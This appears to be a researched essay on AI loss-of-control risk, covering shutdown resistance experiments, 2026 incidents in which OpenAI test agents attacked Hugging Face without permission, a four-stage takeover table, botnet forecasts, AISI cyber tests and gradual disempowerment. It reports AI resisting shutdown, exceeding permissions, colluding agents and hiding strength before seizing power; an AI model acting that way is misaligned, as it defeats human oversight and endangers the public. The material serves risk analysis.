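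Their argument relies on the difference between what a model can do and what it changes in the world. Narayanan divides the path from one to the other into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. The last takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. It took 40 years to redesign factories around power that could be sent wherever it was needed. AI faces similar delays from regulation, unreliable performance and the difficulty of fitting it into existing systems. For now, Narayanan thinks, an agent can be general-purpose, automated or suitable for high-stakes work, but not all three at once. If so, society will discover many faults while AI still has a limited role in high-stakes work.

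Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a new model could transform the economy within months, but it gives less protection against harm. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote on their blog that slow adoption supports their claims about jobs, whereas their claims about misuse depend on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an agent that causes harm on its own while its developer is still testing it.

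The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to change part of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. These concessions are important because their original case relied on ordinary safety practice as well as slow adoption.

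They still think people can keep control. In their view, known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and extra money would do more good spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they govern themselves. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if people invest enough in it. By November, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues were calling for a broad set of defences to limit the damage when alignment fails. They also expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their optimism now depends less on slow AI progress than on institutions doing their work.

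*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from May 2026, argues that gradual effects do not imply continuity with past technologies, since a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. The essay also rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be right. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults, but also time to become dependent on the technology. Factories that had reorganised around electricity, for example, could not easily go back to steam.

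### Whether people could switch a system off

If all else failed, people might turn the system off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that nobody has shown this would be difficult in the cases that matter most. An argument about existential risk requires that it be hard to build a capable system that would accept a shutdown request even when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. It isn't enough that some systems sometimes avoid being switched off.

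Thorstad finds the usual argument from instrumental convergence too weak to show that an agent would cause a catastrophe to survive, because it may care about other things more than survival, and a catastrophe would ruin many aims. The experiments do not show this either. Palisade's larger study tested 13 models on maths problems and found that the three most capable resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which needed the most emphatic wording to come down to 2%. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three models that a more capable system would replace them, the resistance disappeared, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the models feared replacement. None of these models was doing anything harmful, so the results are little evidence of whether a model would cause a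 catastrophe.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. He proves from six assumptions about the agent's preferences that it will reliably try to stop them if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. If it prefers what follows a shutdown, it will press the button itself. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button.

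Thorstad replies that being asked to stop changes what an agent should expect. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on a walk, but drops it when told to. A numerical example shows how this could work for a machine. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10, being switched off at 0 and causing a catastrophe at −1,000:

Before the request, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe: 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 9

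After the request, with a 5% chance: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ −40

The agent first prefers to continue, then takes the request as a warning and prefers to stop. But this depends on the agent valuing the catastrophe at −1,000. An agent that did not mind the catastrophe would value continuing at 10 both before and after the request, and would resist. Thorstad accepts this, and says that anyone who expects such indifference must argue for it. Indifference is a strong assumption, but so is the assumption that training will reliably make systems care about the right things.

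Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár suggest a reason to expect bad behaviour in new situations. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and that training places no limits on the rewards the agent assigns to situations it has never met. For example, a very patient agent in a new situation could either shut down or reach one of nine other states to which it can keep returning. Each of these ten options is equally likely to carry the highest reward, so the agent would choose to shut down at most about one time in ten.

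Thorstad rejects the assumption that a model is equally likely to act either way in a new situation. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will not have an even chance of stealing an albino one, because it has learned something about theft. This is convincing, and the experiments on emergent misalignment also show that models carry lessons into new situations, though in those experiments the lessons were bad. Generalisation can therefore make a system more or less likely to accept shutdown in a new emergency, depending on how well it was trained.

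Thorstad also warns about what could be lost in solving a problem that may not exist. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. In a game where pressing a button gives an agent more time to collect coins, such an agent picks at random between a short game and a long one, and would do so even if the long game offered a hundred times as many coins. Researchers call this loss of performance a safety tax. A high safety tax is a particular problem under competition, because companies have a reason to avoid safety measures that reduce performance.

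Thorstad's objections weaken the case for an existential catastrophe more than the case for serious damage. A system that obeys every shutdown request can still do great harm if nobody knows when to shut it down. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could have shut down its agents, but it didn't know at first that they were responsible.

### Small incidents as warnings

Kapoor and Narayanan see the events of 2026 as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. Misbehaving agents came to public attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. The warnings seem to have had some effect. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest tests until it had made repairs. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced changes to its testing and monitoring,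 and gave outside researchers access to information about the attack.

In the months before the attack, OpenAI did not halt its test after early warning signs, and its agents attacked another software service. These events were as informative as the later attack, but the main response came only after agents harmed another well-known company and the story became public. Newton points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail, so a less open company might have left others with little to learn from.

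People also disagree about how to respond to a warning. A bill in the United States would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model during a loss of control. According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, the chief executive of Hugging Face wanted companies to report attacks by AI models publicly but did not endorse the bill. Sinha counts at least one surge of alarm about AI safety each year since 2023, so public attention may not last long enough to settle the matter.

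So far, small incidents have prompted repairs, mostly after they affected someone outside the company. These incidents have been useful partly because the agents left so many traces. If later systems hide their mistakes better, a year without incidents could mean that the repairs worked or that people no longer saw the failures.

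## Sudden loss of control to AI systems

In a sudden loss of control, one AI system, or many acting together, would gain so much control over machines, money or people within days to months that nobody could take it back. After the incidents of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the AI Security Institute could make repairs because they still controlled their own computers. A sudden loss of control need not kill anyone, and it could begin with an aim as ordinary as passing a test, but it would require AI to do far more than any agent has managed so far.

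### Four stages of a takeover

| Stage | What the system needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A chance to act outside its intended limits, through weak security or because people have given it wide authority | Isolation, narrow permissions, close monitoring |
| Access to resources | Computing power to run on, and money, accounts or human helpers to act through | Spending limits, identity checks, early detection |
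| Resistance to correction | A way to carry on when people try to stop it, by hiding, spreading or becoming too costly to remove | Prompt shutdown, backups, services that can run without it |
| Decisive advantage | More power than all its opponents could muster together | Strong rivals, human control of power stations and factories, governments that cooperate |

The stages can overlap or come in a different order. A government that put an AI system in command of its armed forces, for example, would give it enormous resources before the system had done anything wrong. Most attempts would probably fail early. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found an opportunity and gained some access to outside computers, but they never came near a decisive advantage.

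An AI system becomes harder to stop as it gains resources. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. RAND also found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, so people might detect the danger but lose time deciding whether it was serious.

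A slow takeover gives people more chances to notice. Suppose they have a constant chance d of discovering it each day. The chance that it stays hidden for n days is then:

P(hidden for n days) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If the daily chance of detection, d, is 2%, the takeover has an 87% chance of staying hidden for a week, a 55% chance for 30 days, and less than a 3% chance for 180 days. If d is only 0.1%, the chance of staying hidden for 180 days is 84%. A plan that needs half a year of secrecy therefore works only if the system is very stealthy or people see the signs and do nothing. OpenAI's staff saw some of the signs in May and June 2026 and let their test continue.

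### Three accounts and what they assume

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one project or system dominate the world. Whether anyone could get such a lead depends on how fast AI improves, which Bostrom expressed as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, that effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, each improvement speeds up the next and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady pace.

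If AI capability doubles quickly, a short lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In Bostrom's scenario, the leading system cooperates while it is weak, prepares in secret, and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it.

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, depends less on speed. They tell a story about an AI called Sable, which at first has to work through people, but they don't expect events to follow the story. They compare the situation to a beginner playing chess against a much better program. The beginner can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. The argument holds only if AI goes far beyond human ability, as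 MIRI expects, and if that ability outweighs whatever advantages people start with. In chess both sides start with the same pieces, but even a perfect player who started with only a king would lose to a competent amateur.

*AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a takeover that people largely make possible. AI systems automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence late in 2027. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States and China are racing, and officials keep giving a misaligned system more authority despite evidence that something is wrong. By 2030 the system controls enough industry to do without people, and kills them. In the other, the developers slow down and restore oversight.

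| Account | Speed | Main source of the system's power | Assumption most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Anything from minutes to decades, with a fast rise favouring a single winner | Self-improvement followed by secret preparation | One system can outrun every rival |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not essential to the argument | Far greater ability at nearly everything | Ability outweighs people's head start |
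| *AI 2027* | About three years, with a quick final step | Authority that competing companies and governments hand over | People ignore or miss the warnings |

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's team pushed back its forecasts for the main milestones, and The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as now expecting "around 2030", with much uncertainty. He added that the team's forecasts had already been later than 2027 when the scenario came out. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, complained of substantial errors in press coverage of the change in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By August 2026, the team had moved its forecasts slightly earlier and was somewhat more confident in them, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

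One milestone in these updates is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The revisions mainly concern when that will happen and provide little evidence about whether a takeover would follow. That depends on how aligned the systems are, how much authority people give them, and how many systems there are. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a piece by Steven Veld on what happens when several superhuman AIs compete for control.

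### Amodei's forecast of a swarm

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be able to seize control of the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. It would do so through a lasting botnet, a large group of devices controlled by someone other than their owners, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The swarm he had in mind would be as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face and more capable, but it would not need to be superintelligent. He expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

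Amodei forecast what a swarm could do but gave no probability that one would do it. He named the period from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. He also estimated less damage than the trillion dollars that Carlsmith used as a threshold, so the initial event would be a severe disruption but not, by itself, an existential catastrophe.

Past botnets have been far smaller. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). In 2016, malicious software called Mirai infected over 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak. The internet connects tens of billions of devices, so even 3 million is well under a tenth of one per cent of them. But a botnet can do wide damage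 without controlling most devices, because many services depend on a few providers. In October 2016, devices infected with Mirai helped make several of the world's most popular websites unreachable for hours.

Reactions to the forecast were mixed. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026), though they may not have accepted his dates. Security experts interviewed for Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) doubted that such a botnet was feasible. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) described researchers as especially alarmed that agents had reached the internet and, at least once, coordinated there.

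There is good reason to doubt Amodei's forecast. The internet consists of many kinds of equipment and software with different owners, and a flaw in one make of router is usually no use against another. Traditional botnets spread by exploiting a limited set of weaknesses, but a swarm would have to keep finding new ones, including in well-defended networks, faster than people could fix them. The forecast therefore depends on how good agents are becoming at original security research.

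### The British cyber tests of December 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

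| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which is still very high. No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations.

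AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. A swarm would need a similar skill, so the results make Amodei's worry more credible than it was in September.

The test was much easier than a real takeover in other respects. No person or AI was actively defending the network, which was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave them a better starting position than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the results therefore provide no evidence on whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. A system would need the first two abilities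 to resist correction. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools or bigger budgets might improve them.

GPT-6 Astra did less well in a set of tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top tier.

In the Zero Energy test, people told the models to break in, so their success was evidence of ability, not misalignment. A separate AISI study reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so greater ability has not reliably made models more restrained.

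### RAND's study of extinction

Even a successful takeover would not necessarily end in extinction. In a study published in 2025, a small team led by RAND scientist Michael Vermeer asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then looked for scenarios that would prove them wrong. Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* explains what they found for three possible routes to extinction.

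| Route | RAND's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not an extinction threat | Even all of the 12,000 or so existing warheads would probably leave survivors able to rebuild the population |
| Pandemic | A plausible threat | Extreme lethality may be possible, but isolated communities would have to die as well |
| Climate change | Not from ordinary warming, but possible through far more powerful greenhouse gases | People could move as the climate warmed, but enough of these gases could leave nowhere habitable |

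A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. Every extinction scenario Vermeer's team found would be extremely hard to carry out, and none could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these, but that someone might plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

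Destabilisation and takeover have fewer requirements, as the table shows.

| What extinction would require | Needed for severe destabilisation? | Needed for a lasting takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of killing everyone | No | No |
| Control of key physical systems | Not always, since disrupting them could be enough | Probably |
| Ability to persuade people and hide | Helpful | Probably, at least at first |
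| Ability to carry on without people | No | No, if people keep working for it |

RAND's finding that extinction would be very hard to cause is therefore little reassurance about other outcomes. A nuclear war that left millions of survivors would still destroy many of the institutions that societies depend on. RAND researchers have disagreed about the wider danger. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra said AI was not currently an irreversible threat, while Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought it threatened humanity's future and noted that it could do so without causing extinction.

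The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, raised a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone, because they only need to break resistance. After the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, a country of 9 million surrendered:

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

The group added that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. This also weakens RAND's requirement that the AI want people dead. A system with permanent control might let people die out because it had other uses for the land and energy they needed.

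The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look easier than it was. The Netherlands surrendered to a large invading army that was already in the country and could bomb more cities. An AI would need a way to make its threats equally credible. The occupation also ended within five years because powerful countries outside German control defeated Germany. An AI takeover would be irreversible only if no such outside powers remained, which is why decisive advantage is a much harder stage to reach than gaining resources or resisting correction.

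### Physical and social bottlenecks

Intelligence cannot do everything quickly. Factories take time to build, experiments take time to run, and officials take time to persuade. Suppose a project needs 40 weeks of thinking and 60 weeks of building and waiting. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people finishes the thinking in less than seven hours, but the project still takes about 60 weeks. It goes only 1.7 times as fast:

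100 / (60 + 40/1,000) ≈ 1.7

In Bostrom's terms, this objection is that recalcitrance may rise as a system runs out of things it can improve by thinking. The problem is particularly serious for a system whose goals include survival. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people currently provide. If it disabled society before it could supply them itself, it would soon stop working.

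An AI system that took control could leave people in their jobs, much as human rulers keep power while depending on the people they rule. RAND holds that spreading a pathogen would require capable robots, but the Existential Risk Observatory similarly replies that an AI might hire or persuade people instead. Doing this on a large scale without raising suspicion could be difficult, so the need for human cooperation would remain an obstacle.

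Physical bottlenecks also matter less online. Software can copy itself in seconds, and AISI's tests show how much a model can do in a day without any physical action. The bottleneck objection is therefore stronger against Sable or the robot economy of *AI 2027* than against Amodei's botnet. A system might cause serious disruption online long before it could keep a power station running.

### Defenders with AI

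People defending against an attacking AI system can use AI too, which lets them work faster and find flaws before anyone exploits them. Unlike attackers, they know their own networks, can look at their records, and can physically unplug machines. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers approved security specialists a more permissive version of GPT-6.2. If AISI repeats its test with an AI actively defending the network, the attacker's success rate might be much lower.

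How much AI defences help depends partly on timing. The most dangerous system would probably be a developer's newest model, which might misbehave during testing, before any defender could use it. The organisations that rely most on old equipment are also unlikely to be the first to get good AI defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience, but the next model could arrive before many of them finish.

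Defenders would also need AI systems they could trust. If the attacker and the defender were copies of the same model, they might have the same misaligned aims or blind spots. OpenAI's agents never had permission to cooperate in their test, yet about 700 of them joined an attack. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, though similar training could still produce similar faults.

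### Trade and avoidance

A misaligned system might also decide that fighting people is a waste of resources. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because wars are costly, there should usually be some peaceful deal that both sides would prefer. Suppose an AI and humanity are competing over resources with a total value of 1. The AI would win a conflict with probability p, and fighting would cost each side c. The AI can then expect p − c from fighting, and people can expect 1 − p − c. Both would prefer a deal that gives the AI a share s as long as:

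p − c < s < p + c

If the AI has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 10% of the total by fighting, any deal that gives the AI between 50% and 70% is better for both than fighting. If it has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1% by fighting, it will accept nothing below 98%, which leaves people with at most 2%. That might be enough to live well on if AI had made the economy vastly larger, but people would have little say in what happened next.

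An AI system might need fewer resources to avoid people than to fight or trade with them. A system that only wanted to prove theorems might keep out of people's way if they left it alone. However, people could switch it off or build a rival with different aims, so it would have some reason to limit what they could do. Several AI systems might also make deals with one another that leave people out, as the American and Chinese systems do in the darker ending of *AI 2027*.

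The hardest problem is making a deal between people and an AI last. A company usually keeps its contracts because courts can punish it if it doesn't, and people could hold an AI to an agreement with a similar threat while they were still the stronger side. But if the AI expects to be much stronger in a year, it can accept a fair deal now and break it later. People who foresee this have a reason to act against the AI early, which gives the AI a reason to hide how strong it is becoming.

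## Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their societies without any AI system deceiving them, breaking a deal or seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals might hand over work and decisions one at a time, because AI does each job better or more cheaply, until institutions no longer need people and stop serving them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that steady progress in AI could permanently disempower people in this way, and perhaps lead to their extinction, even if nobody plans it.

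### Why institutions have served people

Economies and governments do at least roughly what people want, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another reason is that institutions can't function without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering.

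In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so businesses have to cater to them. If AI did most of the work, people would earn much less in wages. Businesses would then have more reason to serve whoever had money, which could include other automated businesses.

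Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive to their subjects. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. If AI surveillance and autonomous weapons worked as intended, a ruler could use them without that risk.

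Culture, meaning beliefs, customs and art, has depended on people to spread it. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave 80,000 Hours the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he said rejected violence and sex. A crusade against the Cathars also had a lot to do with their disappearance. Once AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea could keep spreading even if it did great harm to the people who held it.

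### A state that lives on AI profits

In an invented example, a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, including company profits, at 20%. AI then triples the country's output but halves total wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 18 + 8 = 26 | 9 + 54 = 63 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |
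| Revenue lost if wages fall by a fifth | 14% | 3% |
| Revenue lost if a fifth of capital income moves abroad | 6% | 17% |

The government has more than twice as much to spend, so nothing looks wrong. But it now has much less financial reason to keep people healthy and educated, and much more reason to keep the owners of AI companies happy.

Now suppose the government pays half its revenue to its citizens. Before the change, workers took home 42 after tax. Now they take home 21 in wages and receive 31.5 from the government, so they are 25% better off. But 60% of their income depends on a political decision. The government used to lose revenue if it impoverished workers, but it would now save money by cutting these payments.

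Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI instead of its citizens' work to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and are often less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, because it was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so Norway does not show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people.

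A government could also fail to collect its share of the profits from AI. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds that when AI increases companies' pure profits at the expense of ordinary returns on capital, public finances improve only if the government taxes those profits more heavily. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI belongs to a foreign company, which charges a tax-deductible licence fee and books its profits abroad. In the model, corporate tax raises almost nothing in the long run, although a digital levy raises some revenue. The foreign company also reinvests its profits and gradually buys up the country's capital. Citizens of such a country would depend on a government that itself depended on a company it could not control.

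### How a loss in one place spreads

People often use one institution to correct another, as when a government regulates an industry. In the example above, the government made up for lost wages, but this left people more dependent on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". If people also asked the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it would gain more power over what they read.

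The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes in harmful ways. AI companies with much larger profits could lobby against limits on automation and promote the idea that handing decisions to AI is sensible. Voters who got most of their news and advice from those companies' products might be slower to object.

The same connections could help people keep control, since wealthy voters with a healthy press can restrain companies. Something else has to start the decline, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is competition. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may likewise fear falling behind its rivals.

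They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, or even become richer, but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because automated industries outbid them for land, energy and materials. The first could turn into the second slowly. If people's incomes grew by 3% a year and the price of land and energy by 5%, then after 50 years incomes would be more than four times as high, but would buy only 38% as much land and energy:

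(1.03 / 1.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.38

### Steering by what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a society that gradually loses control of its direction because AI is good at achieving whatever people can measure. Suppose a city uses AI to reduce crime and judges it by the number of reported crimes. Preventing crime lowers the number, but so does making crimes harder to report. If companies, news services and governments all use AI to improve figures like this, the figures may keep improving while people lose the ability to tell whether their lives are getting better, or to change course if they aren't.

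In the discussion below the post, Christiano explained that he did not expect the systems in this phase to kill people, because developers can train against harm they can see. The problems would involve facts too complicated for people to follow. He also expected the phase to be short, perhaps about a year, before systems that had come to seek influence took over by force. On this view, the gradual loss of influence is the last period in which people could prevent the takeover. Christiano still thought it more likely than not that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

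Another researcher, Carl Shulman, replied that such a halfway state would not last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better-aligned ones and undo most of the damage. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control.

### Whether obedient systems could still do this

Christiano's drift requires moderately misaligned AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every system did what its operator asked, because the operators would be companies and governments competing with one another. The main critic of this claim is Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people stage coups. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes, Davidson argues that obedient AI would probably concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from everyone.

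| Version | How the AI systems behave | Misalignment required | Who loses influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift towards measurable targets | They improve the figures, not what the figures stand for | Moderate | Everyone |
| Institutions that no longer need people | They serve the companies and governments that run them | Little or none in any one system | Everyone, eventually |
| Concentrated power | They obey and truthfully advise their owners | None | Most people, but not owners and leaders |
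| Tolerated misalignment | They spend most of what they produce on their own aims, without seeking power | Moderate and lasting | Everyone |

Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if truthful AI systems were warning them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He finds the scenario in the last row of the table more plausible than he expected. In it, people compete by using AI that gives them a small benefit and keeps the rest, and adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable.

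Kulveit replied beneath the essay that an institution's AI systems would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say over it. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side fought and executed one, and another was overthrown, which is closer to a takeover than to gradual drift.

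The reader is right about the kings, but leaders can also lose control without violence. A chief executive who refuses to automate may be replaced by one who will, and a minister who insists on reading everything may hold up the work. People at the top would therefore plausibly have less control than Davidson assumes, though they might still keep some, particularly if they were few enough to reach an agreement. For everyone else the difference may be small, because a society in which a few hundred people control the economy, the army and the news has already lost most of what democratic institutions are for.

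### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

People are delegating more work to AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Fortune reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that 80% of the delay in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Companies that want to move faster therefore have an obvious reason to let agents proceed without waiting.

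Effects on jobs are less clear. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, but this could also mean that the company hired more senior people. Companies interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring. All 58 were Anthropic's customers, so they may not be typical.

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI doubles the normal growth rate. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than anything in economic history. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that modest progress in AI would soon make people economically unnecessary.

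*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about AI's influence on personal decisions. The study used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, did not count by itself. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, feeling that the words weren't their own.

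Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data came from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, and the mix of users may have changed. Users also gave conversations with these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, who worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, see a possible link because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflected what the people in them valued.

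None of this is evidence that the loss is permanent. An employee who delegates six hours of work to agents today can stop tomorrow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Better evidence would be a case where people tried to take back an important decision and couldn't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. These would be better measures of human influence than hiring figures.

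### Property, votes and the law

People do not need wages if they own the machines. Davidson argues that human owners would by default receive all the income from AI, and that if AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Income would be very unequal, but people as a whole would not be poor.

Duvenaud thinks ownership is less secure than it looks. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2025, ordinary investors could not directly buy shares in several of the biggest AI companies. Someone who loses their savings today can usually work and start again, but a person whose labour had no value could not. Property also depends on courts and governments to enforce it, so people would rely on the state when it needed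 them less. Duvenaud admits that he cannot decisively explain why people could not go on collecting a small share forever.

Davidson suggests that governments could use taxes on AI to give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. This would be better than yearly payments because people's income would not depend on each new budget. A later government could still change the law, so the scheme would need political protection.

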